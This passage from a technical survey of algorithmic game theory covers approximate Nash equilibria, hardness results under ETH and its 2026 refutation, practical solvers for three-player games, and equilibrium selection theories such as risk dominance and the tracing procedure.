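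There are at most nᵏ k-uniform strategies for each player. For a fixed ε, k is proportional to log n, so the running time is n raised to a power proportional to log n. This running time, called quasi-polynomial, grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,000, n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. For n = 1,000,000, the two numbers are about 10¹²⁰ and 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰.

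The constants matter a great deal at practical sizes. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's own bound is k = 12·ln(n)/ε². With 1,000 strategies per player and ε = 0.1, that is about 8,300 draws, more than there are strategies. The tighter calculation above still gives about 1,660. With the original bound, the algorithm would have to check about 10²⁷⁵⁰ pairs of mixed strategies. Solving a linear program for every pair of supports takes only about 10⁶⁰² steps and finds the exact best equilibrium. At ε = 0.1, the original bound falls below the number of strategies only when each player has more than about 11,200.

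### Three or more players

With three players, the payoff of a strategy depends on two sampled opponents, so we replace the opponents' strategies one at a time. We first swap the second player's equilibrium strategy for the sampled one and leave the third player's unchanged. The payoff is again an average of k independent numbers. Then we swap the third player's strategy, and the same bound applies. If each swap changes every payoff by at most ε/4, the total change is at most ε/2, and the rest of the argument works as before. This takes 8·ln(12n)/ε² draws, or about 7,500 for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. With m players there are m − 1 swaps, and k grows roughly with the square of that number, so the search still takes quasi-polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

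Sampling also avoids the irrational probabilities that make exact three-player equilibria awkward. In the three hunters' game, the mixed equilibrium has each hunter play Stag with probability 1/√3, about 0.5774. Suppose 15 of 26 draws come out as Stag, so each hunter plays it with probability 15/26, about 0.5769. Stag then has an expected payoff of 3·(15/26)² = 675/676, and Hare has a payoff of 1. A hunter who switched entirely to Hare would gain less than 0.001. A computer can check this using only arithmetic on fractions.

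Deligkas and his co-authors extended the method to the existential theory of the reals. They proved that if a statement's variables must lie in a bounded region and it has an exact solution, then it also has a k-uniform solution that satisfies each constraint to within ε, where k depends on features such as the number of constraints. For many statements about games, a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm can therefore either find an approximate solution or establish that no exact one exists.

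The region has to be bounded. Without bounds, Deligkas and colleagues prove that the approximate problem is as hard as the exact one. They use repeated squaring to force a variable t to be enormous, then replace an equation p = 0 with t·p = 0. An error of ε in the new equation is an error of at most ε/t in the old one, which is too small to matter. This trick does not work in a game because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

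### What polynomial time can guarantee

If ε is large, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game is easy. Choose any row i, let j be the column player's best reply to i, and let k be the row player's best reply to j. The column player plays j, and the row player plays i and k with probability 1/2 each. The row player already plays a best reply half the time, so they can gain at most 1/2 by switching. The column player can gain only when the row player plays k, which is also half the time, so this profile is a 1/2-equilibrium. In 2008 Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis lowered ε to 0.3393 with a more complicated polynomial-time algorithm.

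Finding an approximate equilibrium appears to be harder when it must also have a high total payoff. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtác, 2011) gives a simple algorithm that finds a 1/2-equilibrium with the best possible total, and evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same for an ε-equilibrium with any ε below 1/2.

A much weaker guarantee adds almost no difficulty to finding an approximate equilibrium. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński proved that any polynomial-time algorithm for ε-equilibria yields one for ε′-equilibria, for every ε′ above ε, whose total payoff is at least a constant fraction of the best. To see why this is plausible, suppose both players in an ε-equilibrium shift a probability of 0.01 to the row and column of the cell with the highest total payoff. They then play that cell with probability at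 least 0.0001, so they get at least a ten-thousandth of the highest total. The change adds at most 0.03 to what either player could gain by deviating. For exact equilibria, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any fraction of the best total payoff unless P = NP.

### Hidden cliques

The sampling algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly best ε-equilibrium. The problem is probably not NP-hard, because if it were, the sampling algorithm would solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, which most theorists consider very unlikely. Lower bounds therefore rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP.

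Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer gave the first such bound in 2009. They started from the hidden clique problem, a random version of forming a committee. Someone flips a fair coin for each pair of n employees to decide whether they are compatible, then secretly picks a small group and makes all its members compatible with one another. The task is to find the group.

With a million employees, the largest compatible committee that arises by chance has at most about 40 members, so a hidden group of 100 is larger than any chance committee. Trying all sets of about 60 employees will find it, because a compatible set of that size from the group reveals the rest. This takes quasi-polynomial time. Polynomial-time algorithms are known only for much larger groups, of about √n employees, or 1,000 here. The hidden clique conjecture is that finding smaller groups requires quasi-polynomial time.

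In Hazan and Krauthgamer's game, the players gain by naming compatible employees. Extra strategies let each player punish an opponent who names only a few different employees, much as the mean choices do in the committee game. A high total payoff requires both players to spread their choices over many employees who are nearly all compatible, and these employees can be used to find the hidden group. For a certain small constant ε, an algorithm that finds ε-equilibria whose total payoff is within ε of the best would therefore also find hidden groups of 5·log₂ n employees.

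Braverman and his co-authors see the reliance on random instances as the main weakness of this evidence. Random instances are often easy even when the worst instances are hard, so the hidden clique conjecture could be false even if P ≠ NP.

### From formulas to games of size 2^√n

Braverman and his co-authors replaced the hidden clique conjecture with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that 3-SAT on n variables takes time at least 2ᶜⁿ for some c > 0. Their reduction has three steps.

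Approximate equilibria are too coarse to separate an assignment that satisfies every clause from one that misses a single clause, so the reduction first widens the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. The PCP theorem from complexity theory gives a polynomial-time way to rewrite a formula as a longer list of constraints, each on two variables. If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment meets every constraint, and otherwise every assignment breaks most of them.

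The next step turns the constraints into a game for two cooperating players and a referee. The referee's questions to the two players must be independent, because players in a normal-form game choose their strategies independently. This rules out picking a random constraint and asking each player for the value of one of its two variables. If the referee instead picked the two variables independently, they would almost never share a constraint.

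The solution is birthday repetition, a method by Aaronson, Russell Impagliazzo and Dana Moshkovitz. The referee independently asks each player about a random set of about √n variables. Theorists call a game with independent questions a free game. With 10,000 variables and 100 in each set, there are 10,000 pairs of variables with one from each set. If each variable appears in d constraints, an average of d constraints link the two sets. The method's name refers to the fact that a room of only 23 people probably contains two with the same birthday, because they form so many pairs.

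The last step removes the referee. In the final game, a strategy consists of a set of about √n variables and a value for each. Both players get a payoff of about 1 if their values meet the constraints between their sets, and 0 otherwise. The players could cheat by always naming the same two sets, so each can also choose to name a smaller set of variables and win a large amount from the opponent if the opponent's set contains any of them. This forces both players to spread their choices over all the variables.

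If the formula is satisfiable, the game has an exact equilibrium in which each player gets 1. If it is not, then for a fixed ε, every ε-equilibrium has a low average payoff. When the formula has 10,000 variables that each take two values, a player has about 10²⁷² strategies, while the variables have about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible assignments.

Braverman and colleagues build the game in time 2^√n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If N is the size of the game, log N is about √n, and N^(log N) is about 2ⁿ. An algorithm much faster than N^(log N), such as a polynomial one, would solve 3-SAT in time 2ᶜⁿ for every c > 0 and contradict ETH. If ETH holds, the sampling algorithm is therefore the fastest possible for a constant ε, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

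Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley and Rahul Savani strengthened this result in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. They noticed that the version of the PCP theorem used by Braverman and his co-authors lengthens the formula to n^(1+o(1)), slightly more than a lengthening by logarithmic factors, so it supports a bound of N^((log N)^(1−o(1))), a little lower than stated. They instead used Irit Dinur's PCP theorem, which lengthens the formula only by logarithmic factors, and a different way to punish uneven choices. Their bound applies to every ε below 1/8 and has a larger exponent.

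They also proved the same bound for approximate versions of many questions that are ∃ℝ-complete for exact three-player equilibria, such as whether a game has an ε-equilibrium that gives each player at least a given payoff, one in which a player uses only strategies on a given list, or two ε-equilibria that are far apart. These bounds hold for two-player games, and adding a third player with only one strategy extends them to three-player games.

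### Finding any approximate equilibrium

Those results concern equilibria with a special property, but Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that finding any ε-equilibrium of a two-player game also takes quasi-polynomial time, for some very small constant ε, under a different assumption called ETH for PPAD. This assumption states that the end-of-the-line problem takes time about 2ⁿ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where n is the combined size of the two circuits.

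Rubinstein's constant is far smaller than 1/8. For ε between the two, the known hardness results therefore apply only to finding an approximate equilibrium with a high payoff. For ε below Rubinstein's constant, finding any approximate equilibrium is already hard under his assumption, so requiring a high payoff adds little difficulty.

Birthday repetition did not carry over directly to this problem because there was no PCP theorem for PPAD, as Rubinstein (2017) explains in *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. Such a theorem would show that, in the gate games that encode end of the line, it is as hard to satisfy most of the gates approximately as to satisfy all of them. Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured a precise version. Rubinstein found a different way to construct a game of size about 2^√n.

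*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that the sampling algorithm's dependence on ε is also optimal, assuming both ETH for PPAD and the PCP conjecture. The exponent in the algorithm's running time is about log N/ε², where N is the number of strategies. Earlier methods could only prove a lower bound of log N/ε on this exponent, which is a hundred times smaller at ε = 0.01. Golowich developed the new proof with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The proof gives one player much larger sets of variables than the other. That player may choose only from a short list of value combinations, and mixtures of these can represent every assignment the proof needs.

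### The refutation of ETH

Golowich's paper, dated 10 September 2026, also contains a matching bound for free games that assumes ordinary ETH, which was refuted within weeks. According to *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic's model found this algorithm on 16 October. OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later.

Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which is a harder problem than 3-SAT. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate one of OpenAI's methods with the formula (x or y) and (y or z). A clause scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. We multiply the two scores for each of the eight assignments and add the products, which gives 5, the number of satisfying assignments. We cannot count for each clause separately because the clauses share y.

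We now replace y in the second clause with (1 − T)·y + T·z, where T is any number. The score of a clause such as (y or z) is the polynomial 1 − (1 − y)(1 − z), which is also defined for values other than 0 and 1. The sum becomes 5 − 2T, and its value at T = 0 is the count we want. At T = 1 the second clause depends only on z, so the sum splits into a product of two smaller counts. Three assignments of x and y satisfy the first clause and one value of z satisfies the second, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. Since the sum is linear in T with slope −2, a value of 3 at T = 1 means a value of 5 at T = 0.

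For large formulas, the algorithm chooses several values of T at which the formula nearly splits into groups of variables. It computes the sum and its rates of change at those values, then uses them to reconstruct the sum at T = 0. Each group contains a slowly shrinking fraction of the variables, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's sharpest bound uses another method, which combines small tables along a network. In November, John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a shorter refutation, an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

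The speed-up is purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Dias and Lima found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

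### Which lower bounds survive

The table lists the assumption behind each lower bound and the effect of the refutation.

| Source | What is hard to find | Values of ε | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazan and Krauthgamer | An ε-equilibrium with nearly the best total | A small constant | Hidden clique conjecture | None |
| Austrin and colleagues | An ε-equilibrium with nearly the best total | Any constant below 1/2 | Hidden clique conjecture | None |
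| Braverman and colleagues | An ε-equilibrium with nearly the best total | A small constant | ETH | Premise false; a slightly weaker bound probably holds |
| Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani | An ε-equilibrium with nearly the best total, or with other properties | Any constant below 1/8 | ETH | Premise false; a slightly weaker bound probably holds |
| Rubinstein | Any ε-equilibrium | A very small constant | ETH for PPAD | Premise still stands |
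| Golowich | Any ε-equilibrium | Values that shrink as the game grows | ETH for PPAD and the PCP conjecture | Premise still stands |

NP-hardness results are unaffected. As Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. Theorems that assumed ETH no longer have proofs, however, and one has to check whether a weaker assumption can replace it.

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt formulated in 1990. They prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with SH because they divide the exponent only by a factor of roughly √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Brunner and colleagues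 also show that SH can replace ETH in reductions that take up to 2^(n^a) time, for any constant a below 1, though the conclusion is slightly weaker.

They do not discuss equilibria, but their theorem seems to cover the reduction to games of size about 2^√n. A polynomial-time algorithm for nearly best ε-equilibria would solve 3-SAT in time about 2^√n. For a million variables, the exponent would be about 1,000, compared with about 700,000 for OpenAI's algorithm, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in both. The refutation of ETH therefore does not bring a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem noticeably closer.

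The quasi-polynomial lower bounds also hold in nearly the same form under SH. An algorithm that ran in time N^((log N)^0.9) on games of size N would solve 3-SAT in time about 2^(n^0.95), since log N is about √n, and SH rules this out. The same argument works for any other constant below 1 in place of 0.9. The original bound of Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent, so it would follow unchanged from the stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(n/(log n)^c) for some constant c. The new algorithms refute this assumption for c below 1/2 and leave it open for larger c.

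Golowich's bound for free games probably also holds under SH. The proof uses ETH only to rule out algorithms that save a fixed power of the problem size, and SH rules those out too.

ETH for PPAD is a separate assumption, but the new algorithm is relevant to it. One can write the statement "this string is an end of a path" as a 3-SAT formula with about one variable for each gate in a few copies of the circuits. OpenAI's algorithm then solves the end-of-the-line problem in time about 2^(n/√(log n)), slightly faster than 2ⁿ. This doesn't contradict ETH for PPAD, because the hypothesis allows logarithmic factors in the exponent, but a version without that allowance would now be false. Rubinstein's theorem, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* presents it, fails only if some algorithm solves end of the line in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for a constant c > 0, and nobody has found one.

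The other assumption behind Golowich's bound, the PCP conjecture for PPAD, may already be a theorem. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October (Fortnow 2026, *Open No More*), and the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" among them. The title matches the conjecture of Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, which posits a reduction that lengthens the problem only by logarithmic factors. If the manuscript proves the version that Golowich uses, ETH for PPAD would be the only unproved assumption left in the argument that the sampling algorithm is optimal for finding any approximate equilibrium.

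## Computing equilibria of three-player games in practice

Hardness results describe the worst games of each size, so they don't rule out programs that solve small games, or most games people write down, within seconds. Several such programs exist. Some return one equilibrium, some return all of them, and some return one with a proof that no other is better.

### Guessing the supports

We can use Nash's test to find equilibria, as people also do by hand. We guess the players' supports, solve the test's equal-payoff conditions for the probabilities, and check that no strategy outside a player's support would give that player a higher payoff. A player with m strategies has 2ᵐ − 1 possible supports, so three players with 5 strategies each have 31³ = 29,791 combinations of supports, and with 20 strategies each they have about 10¹⁸.

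Most guesses fail, so the order of guessing matters. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005), in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, start with the combinations that contain the fewest strategies in total, so they check for pure equilibria first. Among combinations of the same size, they prefer those in which the players use similar numbers of strategies.

Their program chooses supports one player at a time and rules out strategies as it goes. Suppose it has chosen strategies A and B for the first player. If one of the second player's strategies always gives a lower payoff than another when the first player uses A or B, whatever the third player does, then it cannot belong to an equilibrium with this support, and the program discards it. The program solves equations only after it has chosen a support for every player. With three or more players these equations are not linear,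 so it passes them to a general nonlinear solver.

In the hunters' game, the first eight guesses are the pure profiles, and the search stops at all Hare or all Stag, whichever is listed first. It would have to try all the combinations to find the better equilibrium reliably.

Porter and colleagues tested the search on six-player games with five strategies per player, which have 93,750 payoffs each. They generated the games with GAMUT, a program that produces random examples of many kinds of game from the research literature, such as price competition between firms. The search had a lower median running time than two older methods in all 22 classes of game. On games with entirely random payoffs and seven or eight strategies per player, the older methods solved none of the games within 30 minutes, while the search solved most of them.

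### Solving for every equilibrium

A program can find all the equilibria by finding every solution of the equations for every support. Turocy (2007), in *Towards a Black-Box Solver for Finite Games*, does this by combining Gambit, a software package for game theory, with a solver for polynomial equations. The solver starts from a simpler system with known solutions, gradually changes it into the given system, and follows each solution as it moves. The program then discards solutions that are not equilibria. For example, the hunters' equations 3qr = 3pr = 3pq = 1 have two solutions, p = q = r = 1/√3 and p = q = r = −1/√3. The second is not an equilibrium because probabilities cannot be negative.

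In random games with three players and five strategies per player, an average of about 12,600 combinations of supports passed a preliminary check. The equations for these combinations had about 94,000 solutions per game, of which only 28 were equilibria.

The program does not fully handle games with infinitely many equilibria. Turocy gives an example of a three-player game in which each player has two strategies and some equilibria form a connected curve shaped like the posts and crossbar of an American football goal. The program can detect that such a set may be present but does not describe it.

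### Following a path from an easier game

Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson's 2003 method starts by adding bonuses to some strategies, large enough to make the equilibrium obvious. It then shrinks the bonuses to zero, adjusting the players' probabilities to keep them in equilibrium. A theorem by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens guarantees that such a path of equilibria exists. The profile at the end of the path is an equilibrium of the original game.

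Suppose each hunter gets a bonus b for playing Stag, which may be negative. At b = −3, the payoff from Stag is never more than 0, so all Hare is the only equilibrium. No hunter switches as b rises to 0, so the method returns all Hare. If we start at b = 2 instead, the payoff from Stag is always at least 2, and lowering b to 0 leads to all Stag. The result depends on the starting point, and the method does not favour the better equilibrium. Some theorists have nevertheless used paths of this kind to predict which equilibrium players will choose.

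In larger games the path can bend sharply, and a program that follows it in small steps can lose it. *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2020) reports failure rates for Gambit's version on nine classes of three-player GAMUT games with three strategies per player. The program failed on at most 3% of the games in eight classes, but on 30% of those in the ninth, a model of price competition.

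### Dividing up the strategy space

Newer methods use optimization software that searches the whole space of strategy profiles by spatial branch-and-bound, which divides the space into boxes and discards those that cannot contain a solution. In the box where every hunter plays Stag with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, for example, Stag pays at most 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Hare pays more, so no hunter would play Stag at all. The box therefore contains no equilibrium, and the program discards it without searching inside.

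Ganzfried writes the equilibrium conditions in a form suited to this technique. A yes-or-no variable for each strategy forces that strategy either to have probability zero or to give the same payoff as the player's best strategy. A new unknown s replaces each product of two probabilities, such as qr. The payoffs are then linear in the unknowns, and the only difficult conditions left are those like s = qr.

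The software first replaces s = qr with linear inequalities that depend on the box, which is the set of ranges allowed for the variables. If q and r can each range from 0 to 1, for example, then at q = r = 0.5 the inequalities allow any s from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. If this looser problem has no solution in a box, the software discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two, which tightens the inequalities, and tries again on each half.

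The same procedure can find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Once the program has found the all-Stag equilibrium, with a total payoff of 9, it can discard every profile in which the first hunter plays Stag with probability 0.9 or less, because the total there is at most 8.2. When no remaining profile could have a higher total than the best equilibrium found, the program has proved that equilibrium optimal.

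Zhang, An and Subrahmanian (2023), in *Computing Optimal Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*, speed up the search with an algorithm called CRM, which adds equations that the true products must satisfy. For instance, the probability that the second and third hunters both play Stag, plus the probability that only the second does, must equal q. These equations rule out many of the false solutions that the linear inequalities allow. CRM also reuses products when there are more than three players. For seven players with two strategies each, this reduces the product conditions from 2,044 to 564.

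Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, remove the yes-or-no variables. They multiply each strategy's probability by the gap between its payoff and the player's best available payoff, and minimize the largest of these products, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. If every hunter plays Stag half the time, Stag pays 0.75 and Hare pays 1, so the largest product is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A fast local search first finds a profile with a small value, and branch-and-bound then uses that value to discard boxes. If the program stops early, a player can gain at most the value reached times the number of strategies. In this example that bound is 0.25, and switching to Hare gains 0.125.

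The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it returns | Does it prove that an equilibrium is the best? |
|---|---|---|
| Support search (Porter and colleagues) | The first equilibrium it finds | Only if it continues through all supports and solutions |
| Polynomial equations (Turocy) | All isolated equilibria | Yes, by comparing them, if there are finitely many |
| Path-following (Govindan and Wilson) | One equilibrium | No |
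| Quadratic program (Ganzfried) | One equilibrium | Yes, if we add a payoff to maximize |
| CRM (Zhang and colleagues) | The best equilibrium | Yes |
| Two-stage branch-and-bound (Černý and colleagues) | One equilibrium | No |

These proofs are subject to rounding error. The software works with decimals and accepts small violations of the conditions, up to 0.0001 in Ganzfried's tests. With three or more players, a profile that almost satisfies the conditions can be far from every exact equilibrium.

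### Running times

The next table gives average running times in seconds for three-player games with random payoffs. Turocy and Ganzfried drew each payoff independently from the range 0 to 1, and Zhang and colleagues used the range 0 to 100. CRM maximized the payoff of one chosen player, and Zhang and colleagues found similar times when it maximized the total payoff.

| Strategies per player | All equilibria (Turocy, 2007) | One equilibrium (Ganzfried, 2020) | Best equilibrium (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) |
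|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 115 | – | – |
| 5 | 6,789 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 8 | – | – | 4 |
| 10 | – | – | 9 |
| 13 | – | – | 38 |
| 15 | – | – | 167 (3% unsolved) |
| 17 | – | – | 231 (10% unsolved) |

CRM had a limit of 1,000 seconds per game, and the averages count unsolved games as 1,000 seconds. The times in different columns were measured on different computers, so small differences between them mean little. But for a random game with five strategies per player, CRM found the best equilibrium in a fraction of a second, while Turocy's program took almost two hours to list all the equilibria.

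Each extra player adds a lot of computing time. CRM averaged 25 seconds on seven-player games with two strategies per player, and failed on half of the nine-player games. Ganzfried's method took about a second on four-player games with three strategies per player, but exceeded its 15-minute limit on 58% of five-player games.

Zhang and colleagues compared CRM with a method that stops at the first equilibrium it finds, using random games with three players and two strategies each. Even in games this small, the best equilibrium gave the chosen player a 15% higher payoff on average than the first one found.

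The newest comparison, by Černý and colleagues, used 96 games generated with GAMUT, with five or six players and three to six strategies each. In these games, each player's payoff depends on the choices of their neighbours in a network. With a limit of one hour per game, a version of Ganzfried's formulation solved 19 games, CRM solved 20, and the two-stage method solved all 96. But in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, CRM had needed only 0.1 seconds on average for network games with six players and three strategies each, so a method's success on one set of test games is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

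*Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) addresses games with several rounds and hidden information. It derives tighter bounds on the variables so that branch-and-bound can discard more of the search space, and tests them on a small three-player version of poker.

### How many equilibria to expect

Wilson proved in 1971 that almost every game has a finite, odd number of equilibria. The exceptions, such as Turocy's football-goal game, have coincidences in their payoffs that occur with probability zero in a random game.

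The hunters' path shows why the number of equilibria is odd. It starts, as before, at b = −3 with all Hare, and the bonus rises past 0. All Hare stops being an equilibrium when b exceeds 1, so the path turns back. (Slightly different bonuses for each hunter avoid a tie at b = 1.) As b falls, the hunters mix, each playing Stag with probability √((1 − b)/3), which is 1/√3 at b = 0 and reaches 1 at b = −2. There the path turns again and continues as all Stag for every larger b. It crosses b = 0 three times, once at each equilibrium of the original game. A path that starts on one side of zero and ends on the other must cross it an odd number of times. Any equilibria not on this path lie on closed loops, which cross zero an even number of times.

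McKelvey and McLennan (1997), in *The Maximal Number of Regular Totally Mixed Nash Equilibria*, found the largest possible number of regular equilibria in which every player uses every strategy. Regular equilibria are isolated and shift only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. *Counting derangements and Nash equilibria* (2014) explains their formula with playing cards. Each player brings one card fewer than their number of strategies, and someone shuffles all the cards and deals each player as many as they brought. The maximum is the number of deals in which nobody gets any of their own cards.

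The maximum number of regular equilibria that use every strategy equals the number of ways to redistribute a set of cards among the players. Each player brings one card fewer than their number of strategies and receives the same number of cards, none of them their own. If every player has two strategies, each brings one card, and there are 2 ways to redistribute the cards among three players, 9 among four and 44 among five. A player who brings more cards than all the others together must get at least one back. So if one player has five strategies and the other two have two each, no regular equilibrium uses every strategy.

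The table compares these maximums with the average number of equilibria of all kinds that Turocy's program found in random games.

| Players | Strategies per player | Most regular equilibria that use every strategy | Average number of equilibria in random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 44 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 56 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 346 | 28.2 |

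The maximum number of equilibria of all kinds is higher, because each smaller combination of supports can have its own equilibria. In *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, Turocy (2016) describes a game with three players and two strategies each that has nine equilibria, two of which use every strategy. Nine is the maximum number of isolated equilibria for a game of this size. For more players with two strategies each, Hertling and Vujić (2024) construct games in *Maximal number of mixed Nash equilibria in generic games* whose number of equilibria comes close to a known upper limit.

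### Random games and economic games

Random games are a poor test of a program because many of them have a pure equilibrium. In a game with n players and m strategies each, a cell of the payoff table is a pure equilibrium if each player's payoff there is the highest of the m payoffs that player could get while the others' strategies stay fixed. With independent random payoffs, each cell has probability 1/mⁿ of being a pure equilibrium. There are mⁿ cells, so a random game has exactly one on average. The chance of having at least one approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as the number of strategies grows, so a search that starts with pure profiles often succeeds at once.

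Games with more structure can also be easy to solve because they have pure or trivial equilibria. Porter and colleagues found pure equilibria in many of the GAMUT games, and Černý and colleagues chose network games because the four other classes they examined had trivial equilibria. Porter and colleagues found much harder games by varying the correlation between the players' payoffs in each cell. When the correlation is positive, a pure equilibrium usually exists. As it becomes more negative, there are fewer equilibria, and those that remain tend to use about half of each player's strategies, which is the size with the most possible supports. For six players with five strategies each, the support search went from easy to hard over a narrow range of slightly negative correlations.

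Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game remains PPAD-hard, under randomized reductions, even when random noise of a fixed size is added to every payoff.

Games from economics have structure that random games lack, which can make their equilibria much easier to compute. Turocy describes an experiment on sharing the cost of a congested resource, in which four players each chose one of 21 levels of demand. Each player has more than two million possible supports, but the payoffs imply that a player would randomize only between two neighbouring levels. That leaves 20 supports for a player who randomizes, so a program could check that no equilibrium involved randomizing.

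Games with economic structure can also have many equilibria, which makes the choice among them more important. In one of Turocy's examples, three players each choose an effort from 1 to 4. Each player's payoff is three times the lowest effort anyone chose, minus twice their own effort. If all three choose the same effort e, each gets e and nobody gains by changing alone, so there are four pure equilibria, with payoffs from 1 to 4 per player. A program that looks for pure equilibria finds one immediately, but it may be the worst of the four. Finding all the equilibria took 33 seconds, compared with an average of 115 seconds for random games of the same size.

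## Rules for selecting one equilibrium

Hunters who have worked out all three equilibria of their game still have to guess which one the others will play. A selection theory replaces the guess with a rule that picks one equilibrium in each game. We can compare the rule's predictions with what people do, and ask how hard it is to compute the equilibrium it picks.

### Focal points

In 1960 Thomas Schelling proposed that players coordinate on an equilibrium that stands out to all of them, called a focal point. It may stand out because of its payoffs or because of something outside the payoff table, such as the names of the strategies.

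Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, uses two driving games to show why the names of strategies matter. Drivers who meet head-on each choose Left or Right, and both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Drivers who meet at an intersection each choose Go or Stop, and both get 1 if they choose differently and 0 otherwise. Swapping the names of one driver's strategies turns one payoff table into the other, so a rule based on payoffs alone treats the games alike. But a convention that everyone makes the same choice, such as keeping left, works only in the first game.

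An algorithm that reads only the payoff table cannot find an equilibrium that stands out for reasons not in the table. If an equilibrium stands out because it has the highest total payoff, the table is enough to find it, but doing so is NP-hard.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988. Among its criteria, the theory gives priority to payoff dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the equilibrium where everyone hunts stag payoff-dominates the one where everyone hunts hare.

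Their other criterion, risk dominance, is based on players' uncertainty about each other. In a symmetric game with two players and two strategies, the risk-dominant strategy is the best reply to an opponent who plays each strategy half the time. If two hunters are enough to catch a stag worth 3 to each, Stag has an expected payoff of 1.5 against such an opponent and Hare has 1, so both criteria select Stag. If three hunters are needed, the expected payoff of Stag against two opponents who each play it half the time is 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75, which is less than the 1 from Hare.

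Players need not believe that their opponent is equally likely to choose either strategy, but *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) showed that slight uncertainty about the payoffs leads them to choose as if they did, in games with two players and two strategies. Suppose two hunters each observe the value of a hare with a small random error. A hunter who sees a value above 3 plays Hare, and one who sees a value below 0 plays Stag, whatever the other does. Now suppose a hunter sees a value just below 3. The other hunter sees a higher value about half the time, and probably plays Hare in those cases. Stag therefore yields at most about 1.5 on average, so Hare is better. Repeating the argument shows that hunters play Hare at any value above 1.5. The same reasoning starting from 0 shows that they play Stag at any value below 1.5, which is exactly when Stag is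 risk-dominant.

With three hunters, a hunter who sees the cutoff value has a 1/3 chance that both others saw lower values and will play Stag. The expected payoff from Stag is then 3 × 1/3 = 1, so the cutoff is 1. A hare is also worth 1 in our example, so this theory gives a tie, whereas the coin-tossing test favours Hare. Carlsson and van Damme's *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (1991) compares this approach with Harsanyi and Selten's theory and two others for any number of hunters.

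### The tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten's own definition of risk dominance for larger games gives another answer for the three hunters. Each hunter assumes that the others all play Stag with some probability z and otherwise all play Hare, and treats every z from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Stag then has an expected payoff of 3z, which exceeds Hare's payoff of 1 for two-thirds of these values. The theory therefore starts from the belief that each hunter plays Stag with probability 2/3.

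The tracing procedure, which Harsanyi introduced in 1975, turns this belief into an equilibrium. It uses a series of games indexed by a number t from 0 to 1. A player's payoff in each game is (1 − t) times the payoff against the initial belief plus t times the payoff against the others' actual strategies. At t = 0, Stag's payoff is 3 × (2/3)² = 4/3, so all three hunters choose it. As t increases, Stag's payoff rises to 3, and the procedure ends at all Stag. If the initial belief were 1/2, Stag's payoff would start at 0.75, all three would choose Hare, and the procedure would end there. The outcome changes at an initial belief of 1/√3, the probability of Stag in the mixed equilibrium.

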